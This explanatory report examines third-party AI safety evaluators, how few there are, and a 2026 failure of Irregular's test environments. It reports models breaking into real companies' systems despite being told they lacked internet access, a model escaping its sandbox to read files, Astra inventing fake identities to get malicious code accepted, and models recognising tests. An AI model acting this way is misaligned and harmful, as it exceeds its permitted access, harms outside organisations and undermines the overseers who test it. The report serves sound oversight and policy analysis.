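# Third-Party AI Evaluators as a Shared Dependence of Frontier Labs and Their Insurers

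## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and who relies on them?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. These developers are mostly frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Labs also run their own safety tests, generally with more staff and computing power than any outsider has. Outside evaluators add specialist knowledge, for instance in virology or hacking, and some independence from the company's wish to release its product. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of six technology companies pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

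"Auditor or evaluator" covers several different jobs, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge what a given piece of paper is worth.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and attestation

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, describes one in its post *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company's engineers simulated a medium-sized firm and measured whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in the firm's production database. The model had to scout the firm's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

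An evaluation result applies to the set-up that produced it. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ties a result to "a specified AI system under a specified evaluation procedure". The system consists of the model and its standing instructions, settings, tools and any active safeguards. Changing any of these may change the score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

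An auditor checks an organisation's records, procedures and claims against stated criteria. ISO 42001, for example, is an international standard for how a company manages its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in operation. Manimbo (2026), who runs the ISO and AI services of an audit firm that sells these audits, points out in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate what an AI model outputs. So a company could in principle pass with a model that does alarming things, provided it had proper procedures for finding out and responding.

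If the audit goes well, the auditor can issue a certificate. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received one for ISO 42001 from the audit firm Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). This certification shows customers that Anthropic's system for managing AI risk met the standard, but not how well any particular Claude model resists misuse.

The standards body IEC defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a review, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated", and adds that the statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. Certification is one kind of attestation, which IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) describes as third-party attestation about products, processes, systems or persons. Outside formal standards, people use "attestation" more loosely, for any case where an outsider vouches for something that others cannot check. METR, a nonprofit evaluator,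 did this when it read an unredacted Anthropic safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of what access to private documents makes possible.

Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, divides the work differently, into generating facts and analysing evidence. Irregular's simulated break-in generates a fact. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it mostly judged whether the facts Anthropic supplied supported the company's conclusion. Buck thinks the skills differ enough that it is not obvious one organisation should do both. The possible errors also differ, since a faulty test produces a false fact and a careless review fails to catch one produced by someone else.

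### Who the evaluators are

Each of the best-known nonprofits developed around one kind of danger. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022, measures how well a model can carry out long tasks by itself, especially AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and "scheming", where a model covertly pursues an aim its users did not give it. SecureBio tests models for biological risks. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a shift in the organization's work from checking whether a model knows biology to checking whether the model meaningfully adds to someone's ability to do harm, which is much harder to measure.

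The company Irregular mainly tests what a model could do as an attacker. Gray Swan, another company, attacks the model itself, trying to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its refusals. A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on the other.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work. They have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems that the developers then fixed before launch, which is about the clearest evidence that outside testing changes a product. Both countries also belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026)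 describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

Other evaluators are professional audit firms. Schellman (2024) describes itself as an attestation and compliance provider and a top-50 accounting firm. It was the first body that ANAB, the US accreditation board, accredited to certify companies against ISO 42001. In September 2026 the consulting firm Accenture joined the field with an embedded assessment at Anthropic, which gives Accenture staff employee-like access to the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers similar access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised.

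Labs hire or invite these organisations for three purposes, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. An evaluator can confirm the lab's own tests by rerunning them or examining the method, test the same safety claim by methods of its own choosing, or supply expertise that the lab lacks. In the third case, the evaluator works as an extension of the lab's safety team rather than as a check on the lab, and the lab may have no result of its own to compare with the evaluator's.

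### A test before release, step by step

An evaluation starts with a contract, which the evaluator and developer almost always negotiate privately with each other. The contract sets the scope of the test, the access and the right to publish. The developer's launch date determines the schedule. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. For OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed to five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

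Next the evaluator gets access to the model, usually through an API, which lets software send text to the model and receive its answers. This is called "black-box" access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described access to model internals as highly limited. SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the version the public will use, with the same tools and settings, because results from an earlier version may not apply to the released one.

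It also asks for a second version with the safety filters and safety training removed. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester cannot learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. Testing without refusals measures the raw capability available to an attacker who got round the safeguards. A separate test of whether the safeguards hold requires the ordinary version. Evaluators do not always get both versions, so SecureBio discloses in each report which ones it had.

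Evaluators then run the tests many times, because a model can respond differently to the same task on different attempts. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more, using the model due for release, a baseline model and often others. The baseline matters because a model that can break into a test network is less worrying if models already on the market do it just as often. Testers vary the parameters to cover different threats, and one simulation may last hundreds of turns.

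Irregular puts its typical turnaround at about 48 to 72 hours. There are too many transcripts for people to read in that time, so software has to do much of the checking. This checking is difficult because the model under test is supposed to behave like a hacker. Technical problems also take up some of the time. Brundage and colleagues list API faults that appear only after hours of running, very low limits on the number of requests, and developers updating the model partway through, which invalidates earlier results.

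After the runs, the evaluator writes a report. SecureBio shows its public reports to the developer before publication so the developer can point out confidential business information, but the developer cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio gives scores only as overall statistics, which stops a developer from training its model on the tasks that went badly, and it keeps one set of tasks to itself. Other evaluators may work under weaker terms.

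The public mostly sees evaluators' work through the system card, a safety report that the developer writes and publishes with a new model. It describes the model's properties and risks and includes results from internal tests and often from external ones. The developer may summarize several days of outside work in a short passage that gives little detail on method and sometimes omits the evaluator's name. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without identifying who did it. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's when it can, to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

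### Who uses the results, and for what

Developers are the first to rely on evaluations. Labs have written policies that tie certain capabilities to certain precautions. In the usual sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, tests establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended real systems, without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, expanded safety testing, and paused some internal work. Those evaluations were internal, so the episode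 shows that test results can strongly affect a developer's decisions, but not how much the outside results influenced this one.

A company's board needs evaluators' results to decide whether management has the risks under control. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive full, unredacted audit reports while the public gets a summary. Their recommendation is weak evidence of what boards read now.

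Regulators have to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer is following the rules. In one documented case, the European Commission is relying on outside evaluators for help. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, that won a Commission tender under the EU's AI Act. Over three years, the consortium is to build SecureBio's existing tests, including one on practical virology, into the Commission's assessment framework. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models before release, so the regulator and a company it regulates draw on the same small group of specialists.

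Business customers must choose which model to buy and what to trust it with. Few of them could test a frontier model properly, but thousands can use the same outside assessment. Insurers must decide whether to cover AI risks, at what price and with which exclusions, and some have excluded AI-related harms altogether. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give both groups the information they need, but do not show that either group already relies on evaluators' results. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, who have a stake in a market for audits.

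### Small suppliers that are hard to replace

Shared dependence means that several organisations rely on one supplier, so a failure there affects all of them. For example, in 2026 a fault in a single simulated break-in scenario built by Irregular affected several of its customers. The dependence can also be indirect. A bank that chooses a model based on its system card relies on the evaluator that produced the card's numbers, but has no contract with that evaluator and may never have heard of it.

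An evaluator's revenue is a poor measure of how much others depend on it. METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, so it would not appear on a list of a lab's largest vendors. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024, and it had already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government.

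A replacement evaluator would need specialists, who are scarce, and the developer's trust, since it would be handling an unreleased model with the safeguards off. It would also lack the old evaluator's private tasks, and so would have no earlier scores on them to compare new ones against. None of this costs much compared with training a frontier model, but it takes time to build, and a lab that loses its evaluator a week before launch cannot get a replacement ready in time by spending more.

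How hard an evaluator is to replace depends on the service. ISO 42001 is a published standard, so a company unhappy with one accredited certifier can go to another for certification against the same requirements. Ordinary security auditing is a mature market with many suppliers. A lab that loses an outside cyber test still has its internal tests. An evaluator is hardest to replace when it supplied knowledge that the lab never had.

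## How few evaluators are there, and why?

The most systematic count so far is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. It matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, the labs ran 68% themselves. Other organisations ran about 166, or roughly two per card.

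The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps to evaluate its models, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs. Some funders would appear several times even if grants were allocated to evaluators at random, but the concentration of funding was significantly higher than chance alone would produce. The comparison does not establish why. Funders may be following each other's choices, or there may be few evaluators worth funding.

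The researchers could only count what evaluators and funders disclose, and labs sometimes leave a tester's name out of the system card. The field is wider than the study found if the unnamed testers are firms it didn't include, and narrower if they are Irregular and METR again. The 68% internal share is also an average over many cards, with about seven evaluations in each. OpenAI's card for its Astra model has ten for biology alone, so either the older cards were much shorter or the researchers counted in larger units. The share for a particular 2026 model could be quite different.

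### Who tested the models of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The table lists outside evaluators with a documented role in these cards, and other labs they have worked with.

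| Evaluator | Risk area | Labs | Work on the September 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cyber | OpenAI | Ran three suites of hacking tasks on Astra |
| SecureBio | Biology | OpenAI | Tested Astra with and without its biological safeguards |
| METR | Autonomy | Anthropic; earlier pilots with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon | Tested Mythos 5.1 for the ability to automate AI research |
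| Apollo Research | Deception | OpenAI | Tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments |
| UK AISI | Deception, and whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning | OpenAI; earlier tests for Anthropic | Tested Astra for attacks on outside systems, sabotage of safety research and the ability to hide its reasoning |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | OpenAI; probably Anthropic | Tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra |

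A lab that is missing from a row may still have used that evaluator. The information on the earlier pilots comes from METR's website, which names all five companies as past partners. Gray Swan's link to Anthropic is an inference. Anthropic reports Mythos 5.1's results on an external "Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark", and OpenAI credits a benchmark of that name to Gray Swan, so the two labs probably used the same attacks.

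These dangers could all cause very large harm, but evaluators are scarce in other areas too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined tests of bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices, by developers and by outsiders, and found the coverage uneven.

An evaluator's share of all evaluations is a bad measure of how much labs depend on it. Suppose three labs each publish a card with 20 evaluations, and one firm runs a single hacking test for each lab. The firm has run 3 of the 60 evaluations, or 5%. But if no other outsider tested hacking, it has run every independent hacking test, and a reader who distrusts the labs' own numbers has no other hacking results to rely on. The Astra card is close to this example, though it covers only one lab. Irregular is the only outside organisation with its own results in the cyber capability assessment,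 and SecureBio is the only one in the biological capability assessment.

Some tests that count as internal also depend on third parties. OpenAI's biology tests include 322 virology questions from SecureBio, and OpenAI's warning threshold of 31% also comes from SecureBio. It is the rounded score of the virologist at the 78th percentile (30.8%) among the 36 who tried the questions. Astra scored about 56% when OpenAI ran the test and about 58% when SecureBio did, with slightly different rules for counting refusals. The similar scores are decent evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly, but no evidence that the questions are good, because both runs would share any mistake in the questions or the human baseline.

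OpenAI and Anthropic also ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym, public benchmarks in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Labs can at least inspect a public benchmark and find problems in it, which they cannot do with an evaluator's private tasks. For example, OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably trace a crash to the intended flaw, so it built a better method and told the maintainer.

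A lab that loses an outside evaluator still has its own test results. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and says that input from outside testers contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which concerns attacking hardened systems without human help. Irregular's outside cyber test alone would have made a weaker case for that conclusion than OpenAI's internal tests did. In the internal tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack, without hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's test, Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. Irregular also saw no successful attack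 on a fully hardened target, though it and OpenAI may not mean quite the same thing by "hardened".

UK AISI's test of Astra's behaviour, by contrast, found misconduct that OpenAI's own test did not. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks with a forbidden but easier target nearby, and Astra never attacked the forbidden one. UK AISI simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inventing fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so the rate in the real world could be much lower. Even so, a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have had a more favourable view of the model.

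### Why there are not more of them

An evaluator needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how a frontier company either opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. The company controls the terms in both cases, so independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, made the same complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, saying that labs give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks mostly result from this.

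Anyone can test a released model through the public interface, but this has become less useful as labs have added safeguards. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. The model refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic's system passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The safeguards may be sensible for ordinary users, but they mean that a tester's score can describe a mixture of two models, or the fallback model alone.

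A good reputation is also hard to build. Brundage and colleagues point out that when a system card leaves out an evaluator's name, other companies cannot easily seek that evaluator out. A small firm could therefore do excellent work for one lab and never get a second client from it.

An outside tester with deep access could also leak the lab's proprietary information, and the theft of a model without its safeguards would be worse. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts who can reach them, but SecureBio needed a version with the biological safeguards off. So the lab has to trust the evaluator's security about as much as its own.

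An evaluator also has to contain the model it is testing. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was running, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Chan told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but do not fully solve the problem, because people cannot easily build a secure container for something far more intelligent than they are.

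Successful hacking tests produce dangerous information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes previously unknown flaws that the model found in a common browser's JavaScript engine, a mobile device and a widely deployed database system. Irregular has to keep the details secret while it reports them to the people who can fix them. A university group might be able to do all this, but a lab has little reason to try an untested group in the week before a launch.

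Encryption could lower this barrier a little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three Google DeepMind staff wrote that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and thought this guarantee would matter most for cyber tests and tests by governments. The collaborators published the method but no score. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran an earlier demonstration with Anthropic and UK AISI. It used GPT-2, a 2019 model, in place of a frontier model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The computation took just over a minute. This work is encouraging, but nobody has yet publicly shown that the approach works for the long, interactive tests that Irregular or Apollo run.

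Skilled people are scarce as well. A hard biology test needs working scientists to write it and more of them to measure how well humans do on it. Besides SecureBio's 36 virologists, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for a test on laboratory protocols and 12 for a test on finding errors in experiments. Another 14 outside experts helped choose thresholds for its newer biology tests. This work has to be repeated as models improve. OpenAI thinks models may have outgrown two of its four tests for the "High" biology threshold and is considering retiring them. If it does, someone will have to find and pay experts for the replacements.

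*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats the shortage of evaluators as a public goods problem. The most qualified evaluators already earn a premium, but the paper argues that market pay may still be below what their work is worth to society. It recommends publicly funded institutes with dedicated programmes for recruiting them. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments have trouble building and keeping enough expertise. UK AISI is a partial counterexample, since it had the speed and skill to design a new test for Astra based on attacks that other models had recently carried out on open-source projects. But one good institute is not enough evidence that most governments could do the same.

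Short deadlines make experience matter more. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a cap on requests, so one group's tests use up another's allowance. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, but had fast access with visible reasoning on only two. Astra also identified a large share of the runs as tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

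UK AISI had similar trouble. It could not complete its tests of how well monitors would follow Astra through long tasks, and on some simulated hacking runs up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. A few months earlier, it could not check whether the final safeguards worked on GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a known problem and confirmed this through its own campaigns with external testers, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

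Apollo and UK AISI are among the most experienced evaluators. They arrive with tasks already written, working software and staff who have run evaluations before. An organisation that still had to put these in place would get very little done in three days. More time would also help established evaluators, but it would probably help newcomers more.

Cost is another barrier. Larger tests use more computing power, and the test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to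 $100,000, so a modest benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before any models are run.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors and makes grants, gave the nonprofit Apart Research $200,000, enough to buy two to four zero-days. The grant was for a six-month task force to test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office.

Irregular avoids some of this expense. Its FrontierCyber suite gives the model real, current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw, so Irregular does not need to know in advance how to break in. If the model succeeds, it has often found the zero-day itself. Someone still has to obtain the equipment, check each success and handle the disclosures. Failures are also less informative, since the model may not be good enough or there may have been nothing to find.

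Irregular, which raised $80 million in 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, can afford this kind of work better than most evaluators. METR uses the labs' models for free, which removes a large expense but makes the amount of testing it can do depend on how much use the labs are willing to give.

### The pull towards the previous tester

Even with several qualified evaluators available, a lab would have a good reason to return to the one it used last time, since it could then compare its new model's results with its previous model's. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber. That score is hard to interpret by itself, because Irregular chose the challenges. It is much more informative next to the 34 that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved on the same version of the test.

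Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol's success rate barely varied with the labels. It solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. The labels therefore don't provide an absolute scale, and the scores are mainly useful for comparing the two models.

A long record of testing also lets an evaluator report when a model surpasses earlier ones. Irregular could report that Astra had solved a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a suite of long, multi-stage attacks, that no OpenAI model had solved before. SecureBio could report that Astra's virology score was the highest it had seen. An equally skilled newcomer might produce better tests and still lack the earlier results needed to make either comparison.

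Apollo's work on Astra is a small example of how a gap in the record limits an evaluation. Apollo wanted to know whether Astra was more aware of being tested than earlier models. It did not have access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. Astra showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo could not tell how much of the increase had already happened in Sol.

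A new evaluator can make up for some of its lack of past results by testing the old model alongside the new one. It needs the lab to supply the old model in a comparable form, ideally with the same safeguards off, and it needs time to run every test twice. Labs have been least generous with time. Each release also adds another data point to the established evaluator's record, so its lead over newcomers tends to grow.

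Labs have legitimate reasons to keep the same evaluators, even though doing so keeps newcomers out. If a lab switched evaluators with every model, its results would be harder to compare over time, and critics could reasonably suspect it of looking for a lenient one.

### Do new entrants widen the field?

The largest newcomer is Accenture. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic then partnered with Accenture to set up what Kalkar and colleagues call a "full-service evaluation practice". Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it should not have the funding and staffing problems of a small nonprofit.

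It also has access that most evaluators lack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, whereas on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power and other industries. Someone who can watch the internal safeguards can find problems that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as a monitoring system that nobody checks.

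But this is mostly a different job from the ones in the table. An embedded assessor does not necessarily know whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. To find out, Accenture would need virologists and a good set of private questions, and it would be looking for them in the same small pool as SecureBio. It could hire SecureBio, but then both firms named on the report would be relying on the same biological expertise.

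Accenture, like the other evaluators, came in by invitation. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms will narrow the purpose of independent evaluation, and they mention early tensions over publishing findings. If other labs use Accenture's practice, each will gain an outside check, but the labs will also have another supplier in common.

Other entrants are much smaller. AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. He also led the writing of the proposal for frontier AI auditing, which calls for the pool of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality. Apart Research and FAR.AI are developing tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office. Their work widens the field, but it does not address the leading labs' hardest questions about hacking and biology.

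Rival labs could also test each other's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, which Brundage and colleagues list among the promising recent developments. Rivals have the specialists, computers and security that newcomers lack, but they also have an interest in the result, so their testing works better as an addition to independent testing than as a replacement.

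The strongest push for new evaluators may come from the law. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year, so demand for auditors will no longer depend on labs choosing to hire them. Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), the term recent US laws use for bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. In September 2026, California passed a framework for designating IVOs, but it does not require developers to use one.

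The Illinois law requires developers to have a third party check their compliance with its requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. Audit and consulting firms already do similar work, and several will probably want the business. The law also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but that description doesn't provide a second test of their models. In 2028, a lab could have several auditors to choose from and still have only Irregular to test its models' hacking abilities.

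## What happened when one evaluator's test environment failed in 2026?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models were supposed to attack invented companies on a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet.

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told that they had no internet access. In a few runs, models got into real systems through basic security weaknesses and took credentials or data. Tests like these run with the usual misuse filters off, so little except the network settings protected outsiders.

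Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that a single badly configured test environment is a problem of supplier management. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several failures occur together because they share an origin. If four labs had separately lost control of four models, the natural conclusion would have been that the models had become hard to contain. Most of the evidence fits Constantin's reading, although Anthropic's later study of its own models complicates it.

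### One lab's review exposes the fault

An unrelated incident at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered.

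Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and began telling other customers. It notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had also exploited a real website, and that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment.

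Meta's disclosure followed on August 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioning Meta about its safeguards. Meta's spokesperson, confirming a story already in the press, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The original story, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

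Google, the last of the four labs to disclose, confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during the same Irregular tests. Irregular then confirmed that all four labs' cases were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July, as reported in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Lab | When the break-ins happened | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
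|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in January, the others from April | July 24; the January case in August | July 30; the January case on September 9 |
| OpenAI | No date given | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | No date given | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | May | End of July | September 18 |

Four of the world's best-resourced technology companies used Irregular's environments, but only Anthropic found the fault, and it was looking only because of an accident at a competitor. According to the public record, Anthropic told Irregular, which told the other three companies. The earliest known case dates from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months, and nothing suggests anyone was about to catch it.

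The labs also differed on whether to tell the public. Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal contacted it. *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Google had thought disclosure unnecessary because, by its account, the model did no harm and stopped each intrusion once it identified the target as real. Google did notify the three companies and federal authorities. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but its practices are voluntary.

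### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's July count was too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. One of these runs, from January, contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then the company had notified every affected party, including the one it could not reach in July.

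Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to Irregular. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has now found its serious cases, though it depends on a model detecting misconduct by other models. The evidence does not cover the other labs. OpenAI's account of what its models did in its own incident relied partly on an investigation by Irregular, the supplier whose test environment had failed.

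### How rare were the break-ins?

Anthropic's first three incidents spanned six runs, because four runs of one test included attacks on the same company. Those six were about 1 in 23,500 of the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed. Irregular put the rate at "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The two figures are compatible but measure different things.

Anthropic's denominator is the number of its own evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Irregular counted only its "advanced" simulations, presumably including those it ran for other customers. Anthropic's January incident is in neither the six nor the 141,006. The rate can't be updated to 7 in 141,006, because the denominator would also have to include the transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic has not published how many there were.

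Both rates may also understate the danger. Neither company has published how many runs used a scenario in which a model could easily stray to a real target. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs used the scenario that went wrong four times, the rate for that scenario would be 1 in 250. The true number could be much higher or lower, and without it nobody can calculate how likely a model was to attack an outsider when it had the opportunity.

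A low break-in rate per run is not very reassuring when an evaluator performs thousands of runs before each release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 independent runs has a 39% chance of containing at least one break-in.

The rarity made the fault harder to find. Irregular explained that break-ins usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Existing monitoring tools don't help much, because they also flag most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test. Irregular's staff had too little time to read everything.

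### One scenario or several?

Anthropic and Irregular describe what went wrong differently. Anthropic reported in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In one, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website, and the model attacked the real company. Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three. As Anthropic describes them, the other two incidents did not involve the name clash. In one, a model released malicious software onto the internet, where 15 real systems ran it. In the other, a model could not reach its assigned target and looked for alternatives online.

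Irregular, by contrast, traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and wrote that all the later public disclosures referred to that same issue. Most of its account concerns the name clash. Its engineers usually check that an invented name is not already taken, but this domain was little known and they missed it.

The two descriptions can be reconciled if Irregular's "issue" means only the name clash. That would fit OpenAI's case, in which the fictional target's name also matched a real domain. It would also fit Google's, in which Gemini guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional company's name and, in separate runs, searched for that name and found other companies' credentials. But the name clash does not explain two of Anthropic's three July incidents. All of Anthropic's cases involved an open connection. If at least three scenarios had one, the fault was not limited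 to a single scenario, and correcting the name would not have fixed it.

Irregular more or less concedes this further down, where it attributes most of the issues it discovered to internet access controls. So its statement about a single scenario is probably true of the incident it chose to focus on, but too narrow to summarize everything that happened.

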